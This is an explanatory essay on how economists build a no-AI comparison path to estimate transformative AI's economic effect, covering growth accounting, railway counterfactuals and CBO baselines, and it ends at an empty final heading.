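# Estimating what the economy would have done without transformative AI

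## The question and the concepts it needs

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. To estimate its economic effect, or the effect of the weaker AI already in use, researchers compare the economy's path with AI to the path it would have taken without it. Once AI has spread, statistical agencies can record output, wages and employment only for the economy with AI, so researchers have to estimate the path without it from older trends, from models, or from workers and firms that use AI less. For future decades, they have to project both paths.

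The comparison path is the constructed course of the economy without transformative AI, and the gap is the difference between it and the path with AI. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) gives a simple example. US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year, will be about $32 trillion in 2026. If AI adds 1.3 percentage points to annual growth, the economy after one year is $416 billion larger than it would have been without AI. After ten years it is about 13 percent larger, which the blog converts to $4.16 trillion.

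That conversion takes 13 percent of today's GDP, but the economy would also have grown without AI. If it grew by 2 percent a year without AI, it would reach about $39.0 trillion after ten years, while the economy with AI, growing by 3.3 percent, would reach about $44.3 trillion. The gap would be $5.3 trillion, a quarter more than the blog's figure, under the same assumption about AI. Roughly four fifths of that increase over the blog's figure comes from growth in the economy without AI, and the rest from the compounding of AI's contribution.

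### Output, productivity and growth accounting

GDP is the market value of the goods and services newly produced within a country. Real GDP removes changes in the price level. An economy that sells only 100 loaves of bread at $3 each has a GDP of $300, and if the price doubles while the number of loaves stays the same, real GDP does not change. Forecasters of the world economy use gross world product, the same quantity summed over all countries. A post from Coefficient Giving (the grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy) explains that gross world product can double if people make twice as many things or if they make the same number of things twice as valuable. Much of what AI does for people at home falls outside GDP because nobody sells it.

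Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If the bakers need 10 hours to make their $300 of bread, their labour productivity is $30 an hour. Many estimates of AI's effect, including the 1.3 points in the example above, are for labour productivity. Applying such an estimate to GDP assumes that AI leaves total hours worked unchanged.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, divides growth in labour productivity into three components: better labour quality (a more skilled workforce), capital deepening (more equipment per hour of work), and growth in total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growth is the output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If output grows by 3 percent and growth in labour and capital accounts for 2 percentage points of that, TFP has grown by 1 percent. Better techniques and organisation raise TFP, but because it is measured as a residual,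 it also includes any errors in measuring output, labour or capital.

The growth-accounting identity puts these pieces together:

output growth = TFP growth + (labour's share of income × labour growth) + (capital's share of income × capital growth)

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, gives realistic numbers for a United States economy without AI. TFP grows by 1.0 percent a year and the labour force by 0.33 percent. Labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. Capital grows as fast as output, at 2.0 percent, so output growth is 1.0 + (0.60 × 0.33) + (0.40 × 2.0), or 2.0 percent a year.

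In this economy output per worker grows by about 1.67 percent a year, while TFP grows by 1.0 percent. The other two thirds of a percentage point come from capital per worker, which rises because better technology makes further investment worthwhile. The estimated effect of the same AI will therefore be smaller for TFP than for labour productivity. OECD economists estimate AI's contribution in the United States at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in TFP terms, which is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour-productivity terms.

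The accounting identity does not establish causes. A comparison path that removes AI's contribution to TFP but leaves the capital stock unchanged still includes the machines that firms bought because of AI. AI can also change the income shares that the identity uses as weights. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues simulate, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, so weights from the world without AI no longer fit the world with it.

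### Percentages, points, levels and growth rates

If growth is 2 percent a year, "AI will raise growth by 1 percent" could mean a rise of one percentage point, to 3 percent, or a rise of 1 percent of the current rate, to 2.02 percent. Writers do not always make clear which they mean. Totals over several years can also be mistaken for annual rates. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compendium of published estimates, lists this as 0.07 percentage points a year, which is the total spread evenly over the decade.

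Large claims about how rich an economy will become are easier to judge when converted into annual growth rates. Few readers have an intuition for whether "10 times richer in 15 years" is plausible. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas converted this claim into a growth rate of 16.6 percent a year, in an essay that rejects predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade.

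A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect raises the growth rate for as long as it lasts. If a new tool makes an economy 10 percent more productive but leaves its growth rate unchanged, output stays 10 percent above the path it would have followed without the tool. If the tool instead raises growth from 2 to 3 percent a year, output is about 10 percent above that path after ten years and 63 percent above it after fifty.

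Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek used both effects in a 2023 projection that Cunningham summarises. They assumed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy's value added. Multiplying the two gives an 18 percent rise in the level of output, which they phased in over ten years. Their "Level+Growth" projection also adds one percentage point to annual growth, because they argue that more productive researchers and engineers innovate faster. They compared the results with the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 1.5 percent annual productivity growth. After twenty years, output is 18 percent above that path with the level effect alone and roughly 44 percent above it with both effects.

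During the first ten years, a level effect is hard to tell apart from a lasting acceleration in growth. An 18 percent level effect that arrives over a decade adds about 1.7 percentage points to growth each year, as a lasting acceleration would. The difference becomes visible only when the level effect is complete and growth falls back. Theory can favour one reading over the other. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, for instance, a one-time increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas without changing its long-run growth rate.

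### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In his rough version, the term covers any AI that "precipitates a transition" as large as the one brought about by farming or by industry, or larger. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

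- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the most significant driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the most significant driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

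This wording already implies a comparison with an expected course. AI precipitates a transition only if the transition would not have come when it did without AI, and identifying the "most significant driver" of a transition requires some view of how much would have happened anyway. Karnofsky did not describe that other course. The condition about jobs can be checked without a comparison path because it concerns what AI can do. He expected AI that met this condition to transform the economy "relative to today", but today is an easy benchmark to beat, since an economy that grows by 2 percent a year without AI doubles in 35 years.

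A later note from Open Philanthropy stresses that "transformative AI" means something bigger than what other writers call a "4th industrial revolution". Researchers have since proposed very different numerical thresholds. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as gross world product growing more than 30 percent a year. At that rate the world economy would double every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years now. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, set a lower threshold, requiring AI to raise total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports.

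With TFP normally growing by 1 percent a year, that bar is 3 to 5 percent. If income shares hold steady and capital keeps pace with output, the growth-accounting identity converts this to output growth of roughly 5 to 9 percent a year. An economy could comfortably meet the economists' definition and still fall far short of explosive growth. Unlike Davidson's fixed threshold, the economists' bar is a multiple of past growth, which serves as a comparison path only if growth without AI would have continued as before.

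### Two communities and the spread of their estimates

Economists mostly start with historical growth rates, national accounts, and data on the tasks that make up each occupation. They tend to state their comparison path explicitly. Baily and his co-authors took theirs from the Congressional Budget Office, and Korinek and colleagues report every result as a difference from a simulated economy without AI.

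Forecasters concerned with AI safety begin from the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes their main tools, which are surveys of experts, prediction markets, and models that extrapolate processing power, investment in hardware, and the computing capacity used to train AI systems. Forecasters usually produce a date for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most economically valuable work, and sometimes a growth rate as well. They often leave the comparison path implicit. Davidson's work does include ordinary growth, at about 3 percent a year for the world until 2100, but as a rival forecast. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of that work, strong reasons to expect 3 percent growth would rule out explosive growth. Davidson is asking which of the two futures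 will occur, whereas an economist estimating the effect of AI needs to project both.

The division is not strict, since Korinek has co-written some projections in which AI adds less than 3 percentage points to annual growth and others in which growth reaches 18 percent.

Cunningham's compendium shows the range in a table of fourteen estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. Acemoglu's is the lowest. The estimates from the OECD economists and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a fiscal research group at the University of Pennsylvania, are close to it. Those from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and Baily's team are higher. The highest come from Korinek and Donghyun Suh's scenario of full automation within twenty years and from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI.

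| Estimate | Listed figure, per year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Points added to US TFP growth |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Points added to US productivity and GDP growth |
| OECD economists (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | Points added to US TFP growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Points added to US labour productivity growth |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Points added to growth, level and growth effects together |
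| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth of output, percent |
| Epoch AI's GATE | 30 | Total growth of gross world product, percent |

Ten of the fourteen estimates are at or below 1.5 points, and none is between 2.8 and 18. Cunningham heads the column "Annual Excess Growth", but in his own summaries he gives the figures of 18 and 30 percent as total growth rates, which still include ordinary growth of 2 or 3 percent. Subtracting ordinary growth hardly changes estimates that large, but 2 points is almost thirty times the whole of Acemoglu's effect, so even a small error in the comparison path could be much larger than the effect itself. A model's output is also not always its author's forecast. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent over the next ten years.

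Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economy growing 7 percent a year doubles every decade, so people who had children at 30 could expect those children to become eight times richer than themselves. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, his rounding of Acemoglu's estimate, might pass unnoticed. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That figure makes sense only as a cumulative total over the decade, because a $32 trillion economy growing 30 percent a year from 2026 would produce about $340 trillion in 2035.

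*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) gives the terms of a bet between some of the people who disagree about how much AI will raise growth. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, and Moll and a partner win otherwise. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession will not count. The bettors don't need to agree on a comparison path because published GDP figures will decide the bet. If growth peaks at 5 percent, Moll's side wins, but how much of that growth was due to AI remains an open question.

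## Choosing the world without AI to compare with

To estimate how much of an economy's growth is due to AI, a researcher has to choose a particular world without AI to compare with. "Without AI" could mean that nobody ever released a chatbot, that today's systems never improve, or that AI keeps improving but never takes over a whole job. GDP in 2035 would differ between these worlds, so AI's estimated effect on GDP can vary with the world chosen, even if the forecast with AI stays the same.

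### Candidate worlds

One option is to remove all generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) from the comparison world after a base year. The gap between that world and one with AI then covers everything the technology contributes. Korinek and colleagues use a world without AI in this sense, and in their scenarios GDP in 2030 is 1.6 to 32 percent higher than it would be in that world. This approach is harder with a base year after late 2022, because millions of people have used generative AI since then and the researcher has to remove its effects from the data.

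Freezing AI at today's capability avoids that problem because the comparison path starts from the economy as it stands. It suits a forecaster who wants to know how much a halt to further development would reduce output. But firms take years to adopt a new tool, so the forecaster also has to say whether they keep adopting existing systems after the freeze. If they do, AI keeps raising output on the comparison path, and the gap between the two paths measures only the effect of later systems.

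Some studies compare a world without AI to one in which AI stops improving. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), the low estimates of AI's effect on GDP consider only the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4. These estimates can be right about today's systems but are of little use for estimating the effect of transformative AI.

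Few people expect AI to stop improving altogether, so a world in which it improves slowly may be easier to imagine. Some surveys use this world as the baseline by having forecasters predict GDP growth under both slow and rapid AI progress. However, a respondent who imagines slow progress may also imagine a recession or war that slowed it.

Another candidate is a world where AI improves but remains an assistant. In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) calls this "Tool World" and finds that an economy with autonomous AI agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average than this world. The comparison is useful to a government deciding how much autonomy to allow, but it leaves out what AI contributes as a tool. In Sytsma's simulations, that contribution adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to baseline growth, which compounds to about 4 percent of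 GDP over the twenty years simulated.

The last candidate is the course that forecasters expected before the technology appeared. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek use an official projection, and O'Neill and colleagues extend the 1950–2024 trend in world GDP per person. An old forecast is attractive because nobody can have adjusted it to suit a later result. But the gap between actual GDP and the forecast also includes the effects of every other surprise since then, such as a pandemic or a trade war. A projection published after ChatGPT's release may already include some gain from AI.

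### What stays fixed and what adjusts

In a comparison world without AI, investors still have money to invest and engineers still look for work. A sensible rule is to hold fixed whatever AI did not influence and let everything else adjust as much as it could over the period being studied.

*Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a review of how economic historians value new technologies, draws on Nicholas Crafts's distinction between growth accounting and a comparison with a world without the technology. Growth accounting measures how much a technology contributed, and implicitly assumes that the resources that went into it would otherwise have been idle. The comparison has to subtract what those resources would have produced elsewhere, which for AI includes what could have been produced with the resources used for data centres.

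Suppose that firms spend 1 percent of GDP a year on data centres for five years, that the capital stock is worth three times GDP, and that capital receives 40 percent of income. Ignoring depreciation and growth, the data centres add 1.7 percent to the capital stock and about 0.7 percent to output. If households would otherwise have spent the money on holidays and restaurant meals, the full 0.7 percent counts towards the gap between output with and without AI. It doesn't count if investors would otherwise have built warehouses and power stations with the same return, because output would then have risen by the same amount without AI.

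The split between these cases depends partly on interest rates. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the economy is slow to add capital, so AI raises the return on capital in the years to 2030. Without AI, interest rates would be lower, and cheaper borrowing would fund some of the housing and factories that data centres crowd out. A comparison path that keeps today's rates omits this investment and overstates the gap between the economy with AI and the economy without it. In the long run, as firms add capital, its return falls back to the usual level and the productivity gains go to wages.

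Other technologies would also be different in a world without AI. Programmers who now work on AI would have improved conventional software, which raises output in the comparison economy. The comparison must exclude any drug or material that researchers could not have found without AI. The population might be smaller too, since a booming AI economy may attract immigrants who would otherwise have stayed at home.

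For policy, it helps to hold the rules constant and let the settings change. A central bank that aims for 2 percent inflation would keep its target in a world without AI but might set a different interest rate. Laws that governments passed because of AI, such as those subsidising data centres, would not exist.

### The American railways

Economic historians have been arguing about comparison worlds for sixty years, mostly over railways. Until the early 1960s, most believed that railways had been indispensable to American growth. Robert Fogel tested this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by asking what the United States of 1890 would have lost without them. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* explains that his answer depended on what other transport was available, or would have been without railways.

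Fogel measured the "social saving", which is the extra cost of moving the goods of 1890 between the same places without railways:

social saving = (price without the technology − price with it) × quantity bought with it

If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise have cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving of the railways would have exceeded a third of national income. His early estimate with canals and rivers available was about 1 percent, though this covered only farm produce shipped between regions.

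In the book he lowered that estimate to 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP, a close relative of GDP) and added the shorter trips between farms and markets within each region. In a review essay on the book, the economic historian Lance Davis explains how the estimate for these shorter trips changed with Fogel's assumptions. If farmers had kept shipping everything at the higher cost, the loss would have been 2.8 percent of GNP. But farmers wouldn't pay more to ship a crop than it was worth, so Fogel let them abandon remote land and counted the lost value of that land instead. This reduced the loss to 2.1 percent. He then studied maps and gradients to find canals that would have been worth digging. With 5,000 miles of these canals and better roads, the loss fell to 1.0 percent.

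Without the new canals and roads, the two kinds of farm trade add up to 2.7 percent, the total that later researchers quote. Fogel's upper estimate for all freight was 4.7 percent. Davis sums up the book's conclusion as a three-month delay, with Americans reaching the income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March if there had been no railways. But if income per person grew by 2 percent a year, three months of growth is worth half a percent of income, which is much closer to the 0.6 percent for trade between regions than to the 2.7 percent total.

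Fogel kept the quantity of freight fixed because he wanted an upper limit. In practice shippers would respond to higher costs by shipping less, so they would lose less than the formula implies. Leunig calculates the size of the difference, assuming that a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity bought by 1 percent. If the price halves, the true gain to consumers is 69 percent of the social saving. If the price falls by 90 percent, it is 26 percent. The same error is easy to make with AI, because people ask chatbots many questions that they would never have paid a professional to answer. If AI cut prices by 90 percent and demand responded as Leunig assumes, valuing all of AI's output at the price humans used to charge would overstate the gain almost fourfold.

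This kind of upper limit also holds only if cheaper transport brings no further gains in the industries that use it. The economist Paul David objected in 1969 that some of those industries might have had lower costs at a larger scale, and suggested that the true benefit could be ten times the social saving. He gave no examples, but Leunig accepts the principle and offers one. The retailer Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages, could operate at that scale only because it could ship goods across the country quickly and reliably.

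#### Letting people and land values adjust

Fogel had kept the places that traded with each other fixed. In an article with the same title as his book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) let farming adjust everywhere. They calculated each county's "market access", a measure of how cheaply it could trade with every other county over the whole transport network. Removing a line in Ohio therefore also affects counties in Iowa that sent goods along it. In their model, workers leave until real wages return to their old level, so landowners bear the loss, and the drop in land values measures it. They estimated an annual loss of 3.2 percent of GNP.

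That estimate is close to Fogel's 2.7 percent, even though it allows far more to adjust. Both estimates assume that businesses already use labour, materials and capital up to the point where another dollar spent on them adds exactly one dollar of output. If people and materials move away from such businesses, those businesses lose no more output than the people and materials cost.

In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) dropped this assumption. They found in the census of manufactures that spending on materials, labour and capital averaged 80 percent of revenue. They inferred that monopoly pricing, difficulty in borrowing or other obstacles kept most counties from using enough inputs, so an extra dollar of inputs would have produced more than a dollar of output. Cheap transport led these counties to expand. The resulting gain appears outside the transport sector and adds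 to the savings measured by Fogel and by Donaldson and Hornbeck.

Its size depends heavily on what happens to the population. The table gives their estimates for 1890 without railways.

| Assumption about people | Population | Aggregate productivity | Real wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population stays the same | unchanged | −5.5% | −32.7% |
| Immigrants and their US-born children are absent | −33% | −14% | −22% |
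| Migration makes 77 percent of its full response | −51% | −20% | −13% |
| People leave until real wages recover | −66% | −26.7% | unchanged |

Aggregate productivity here means the value of output minus the cost of inputs, and its loss is given as a percentage of GDP. A rough calculation reproduces most of the 26.7 percent loss. The value of inputs exceeded their cost by an average of $0.132 per dollar of revenue. Without railways, inputs fall by 1.11 log points, or about two thirds. Total revenue is 1.6 times GDP because firms sell materials to one another. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.234 log points, a loss of 21 percent. The rest of the loss occurs because inputs also shift from counties with large gaps between value and cost to counties with small ones.

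The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice about migration. Holding the population fixed gives the smallest loss of productivity and the largest loss of wages. In the bottom row, where the population is two thirds smaller and real wages are unchanged, total GDP would fall by roughly two thirds, but GDP per person would hardly change.

The population assumption moves the estimate by 21 points, whereas the 99 percent confidence interval around the 26.7 percent is only about two points wide. That interval reflects sampling error in the measured gaps between value and cost. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the truth lies between the extremes. Their result also assumes that the gaps found in manufacturing exist in the rest of the economy. If the other sectors had no such gaps, the loss with full migration would be 16.5 percent.

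They also tried other comparison worlds, again letting people leave until real wages recovered. Adding Fogel's canals reduced the loss only from 26.7 to 23.5 percent. Freezing the railway network at an earlier date, instead of removing it, reduced the loss much more. Productivity in 1890 would have been 15.6 percent lower with only the railways of 1860, and 2.6 percent lower with those of 1880. Railways therefore seem to have contributed about a tenth as much when compared with the network of ten years earlier as when compared with no railways. A forecaster who freezes AI in a recent year should likewise expect a much smaller gap than one who removes it completely.

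The mechanism could work for AI too. In 1997, inputs in American manufacturing were worth more than they cost, by about 30 cents per dollar of revenue, so a technology could still raise output by encouraging other businesses to expand. An estimate that counts only the direct cost savings from AI would leave out this gain.

### Catastrophe

Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, but most economic estimates leave this out. Korinek and colleagues say that their model omits catastrophic risks, and Sytsma assumes that developers succeed in making autonomous AI safe. O'Neill and colleagues include human extinction as one of five paths for world GDP per person between 2025 and 2050.

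Such a path is easy to draw, but GDP is a poor measure of what it represents. Suppose that AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year for ten years and then causes human extinction. On the last day, GDP is 34 percent above the comparison path. A study with a ten-year horizon would record an enormous success, and no one could predict the extinction from the growth figures up to that day.

Averaging over good and bad outcomes does not solve the problem. In a 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38 percent of computer scientists saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction. A 10 percent chance that GDP falls to zero lowers expected GDP by 10 percent. If AI makes the economy about 11 percent larger in the other 90 percent of cases, a comparison of expected GDP would show no net loss, despite the one-in-ten chance of extinction.

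GDP per person can be even more misleading. If a disaster killed half the population but left buildings and machines intact, an economy in which labour receives 60 percent of income would lose about 34 percent of its output, but output per survivor would rise by about 32 percent.

A forecaster can instead estimate the economic gap assuming no catastrophe on either path, and state the probability of catastrophe separately for each. Both probabilities matter, because a world without AI also faces pandemics and wars, and AI might make some of these less likely. Weighing the economic gap against the difference in catastrophe risk requires a judgement about the value of lives, which GDP does not measure. Sytsma partly addresses this by calculating that giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would break even if its other benefits, such as safety, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending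 on how averse people are to risk.

### Writing the comparison down

Before estimating anything, a forecaster should write down five choices. For a study of what further AI progress will add to the American economy, they might be:

- Base year: 2026. The two paths are identical until the end of that year.
- What is removed: every AI system more capable than those on sale at the end of 2026. Firms go on adopting the existing ones.
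- What adjusts: investment, interest rates, wages and work on other technologies. Immigration, tax law and the central bank's inflation target stay the same on both paths, and neither path includes a catastrophe.
- Outcome: the percentage difference in real GDP, with real GDP per person and real wages alongside.
- Horizon: 2036, with the gap reported for every year up to then.

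## Projecting the next 10 to 30 years without AI

After choosing a comparison world, a forecaster needs a GDP figure for each year in it. For the next 10 to 30 years, most forecasters start from an official projection that combines separate forecasts of the labour force, the capital stock and productivity. Until recently, they could often use such a projection unchanged as a no-AI path, but some of the latest projections include a gain from AI, which forecasters have to find and subtract.

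### How the Congressional Budget Office builds its projection

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency, projects the US economy ten years ahead so that Congress can plan the federal budget. It assumes that today's laws stay in force and that changes already written into them take effect. Betz (2025), in *CBO’s Economic Forecast*, explains that the agency first estimates potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce. The estimate has three main inputs: the potential labour force, the services that flow from the capital stock, and total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector. A second model then projects how actual output moves around potential.

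Labour force projections come from demography. Everyone who will be 20 or older in 2046 is already alive, so the main uncertainties are immigration and how many people choose to work. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the share of people aged 16 or over who have or want a job will fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 because the make-up of the population is changing. Immigration can change the outlook quickly. *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that CBO now expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it projected a year earlier.

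Forecasters project the capital stock by adding each year's investment to the existing stock and subtracting wear and tear. CBO expects business investment to grow faster than potential GDP in every year of the projection. Capital depends on the other two inputs, since firms buy more equipment when they have more workers or better techniques for using it.

According to Betz, CBO's projected long-run rate of TFP growth is a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years. The agency then adds the effect of anything that differs significantly from those 25 years. For example, it estimates that an extra $500 billion of federal spending on infrastructure would raise GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if Congress cut other spending to pay for it, and by 0.05 percent if the government borrowed the money. CBO also adjusts for immigration. The recent surge brought in workers who were younger and less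 educated than average, which lowers TFP for about five years, but it also brought in scientists and engineers, whose contribution to innovation grows slowly over ten years.

CBO projects that potential GDP will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. It projects that actual GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics*, a commentary from a Washington policy institute, attributes 1.4 percentage points of that 1.8 percent growth to labour productivity, leaving 0.4 points for growth in the number of workers. It puts CBO's projection of TFP growth at 1.1 percent a year.

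CBO's TFP rate covers only nonfarm businesses, which produce roughly three quarters of GDP, so TFP growth of 1.1 percent in that sector adds about 0.8 points to the growth of the whole economy. Capital deepening and everything else therefore contribute about 0.6 of the 1.4 points, not the 0.3 that subtracting 1.1 directly would give.

### Other projections

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses similar inputs in its long-term scenarios, which cover many economies and run to 2060. The scenarios also assume that poorer countries gradually catch up with richer ones. In the 2021 edition, growth across the OECD and G20 countries falls from about 3 percent a year to about 1.5 percent by 2060, mainly because the large emerging economies slow down. That edition came out before ChatGPT, so it makes no deliberate allowance for generative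 AI, but its population figures are out of date.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts for nearly every country, but only about five years ahead. A forecaster who wants a path to 2050 has to extend them, usually by holding the growth rate from the final forecast year constant. The IMF's forecasts also now include some effects of AI. In its January 2026 update, the IMF listed a surge of investment in technology, including AI, among the forces supporting growth.

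In its Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks private and academic forecasters once a year for average US growth over the next ten years and reports the median. Respondents choose their own methods and decide how much AI to include. The median therefore shows what forecasters expect overall, but AI's contribution can't be subtracted from it because the survey doesn't report that contribution separately.

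Official and private forecasts of US economic growth have tended to be similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.0 percent a year as the typical medium-run baseline and 1.7 percent as the typical long-run one. The White House's latest Economic Report of the President is an exception. According to American Action Forum, it assumes that growth will average 3 percent a year for ten years, with productivity growing by 2.9 percent a year and the labour force barely growing. Since 1948, smoothed US productivity growth has never stayed at 3 percent or more for longer than 12 months.

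### Taking AI out of the baseline

CBO's 2026 outlook includes a boost from generative AI. The agency's summary mentions faster productivity growth as businesses adopt the technology but gives no figure. In *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner report that the boost adds 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade. Bove reports that it makes output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would have been without AI.

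GDP growing by 1.8 percent a year rises by 19.5 percent over ten years. Dividing the final level by 1.01 to remove the AI boost CBO assumed leaves a rise of 18.3 percent, or 1.7 percent a year. This calculation doesn't depend on whether CBO is right about AI. Elmendorf, a former director of the agency, told Columbia Gorge News that he would include a bigger boost if he were writing the forecast now. But even a forecaster who expects AI to add a full percentage point a year should subtract only 0.1 points, because that is all CBO included.

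Sources differ on whether CBO's projection already includes the boost from AI, so it is easy to subtract the boost from the wrong number. The same newspaper describes it as coming "on top of" the 1.1 percent productivity growth that CBO projects, which would make 1.1 percent the rate without AI. Dynan and her co-authors treat the boost as part of CBO's projection. On their reading, if American Action Forum's 1.1 percent is the rate in that projection, TFP growth without AI is 1.0 percent, the same rate that Korinek and colleagues use for their economy without AI. But GDP in Korinek and colleagues' no-AI path grows by 2.0 percent, 0.3 points more than in CBO's projection after the boost is subtracted.

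CBO's long-term projections run to 2056, but Dynan and colleagues note that CBO has not published its assumptions about AI for the years after 2036, which makes those years harder to adjust. If the boost to growth from AI ends in 2036, projected GDP in 2056 is about 1 percent too high for a no-AI path. If the boost continues at the same rate, projected GDP is about 3 percent too high. A study that reaches 2050 or beyond should try both assumptions.

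Comparing CBO's latest baseline with the one from the year before does not isolate the effect of AI, because other parts of the forecast also changed. The January 2025 baseline appears to predate CBO's first AI adjustment, which the think tank CSIS dates to February 2026 in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, although a shorter forecast that CBO (2026) published in January already credited generative AI with supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. But CBO's growth rates after 2026 are much the same in both editions, because weaker labour force growth and other changes offset the gain from AI. The comparison would therefore suggest that CBO expects almost nothing from AI. A forecaster who wants an older view of productivity should combine it with the latest population projections.

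#### AI in investment and past data

AI also enters the baseline through investment. Bove reports that CBO expects business investment to grow by 3.9 percent in 2026, largely because of data centres and their equipment. Those data centres stay in the capital stock if we only lower TFP growth by 0.1 points, but removing them all would ignore what investors would have built instead.

The 1 percent effect on output can include only a little of this investment. An extra 0.1 points a year for ten years in three quarters of the economy directly raises GDP by about 0.75 percent. That leaves 0.25 percent for any capital that the higher productivity attracts, and rounding in the 0.1 could account for all of it. The data-centre boom could easily have a larger effect, since five years of it raised output by up to 0.7 percent in the previous section's example.

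A third source is the 25-year average, which includes the years since ChatGPT's release. If AI had added 0.5 points to TFP growth in each of the last three years, and every year had equal weight, the average would be 0.06 points too high. The assumed 0.5 points is generous, since *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. For now the deliberate adjustment matters more than AI's effect on the past data, but this will change if that effect grows.

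#### Scenarios built on a baseline with AI

Researchers often build AI scenarios on top of a published baseline, so their results measure only the effect of AI beyond what the baseline already includes. In their main scenarios, Dynan and colleagues add 0.5 percentage points a year to CBO's productivity growth. CBO's baseline already includes 0.1 points from AI in the first decade, so the total effect in that decade is 0.6 points relative to a world with no AI. Using CBO's baseline suits their purpose, which is to estimate how far federal debt would depart from CBO's projection, but the 0.5 isn't directly comparable with estimates that start from no AI.

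The difference is larger with a private baseline that includes greater gains from AI. In the central case of Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI*, AI raises US productivity by about 3.5 percent over the next decade, or a little over 0.3 points a year. In the consultancy's "Disappointment" scenario, GDP in the G7 countries is 4 percent lower in 2060, probably relative to the central case. If so, AI could still raise GDP above what it would have been without AI, but by less than in the central case.

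| Projection | Growth or productivity figure | AI in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | GDP grows 1.8% a year, 2027–2036 | 0.1 points of TFP growth a year; output 1% higher in 2036 |
| White House | GDP grows 3% a year for ten years | Expects gains from AI but gives no figure for TFP |
| Oxford Economics, central case | US productivity gains 3.5% from AI over a decade | The 3.5% itself |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Median of individual forecasts | Each respondent decides |

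The White House projection can't be used as a no-AI path because it gives no figure for AI's effect. After ten years, it puts GDP 12 percent higher than CBO's annual growth rate of 1.8 percent would. Treating it as a no-AI path and comparing it with CBO's path, which includes AI, would lead to the conclusion that AI shrinks the economy.

### What 0.3 percentage points does by 2050

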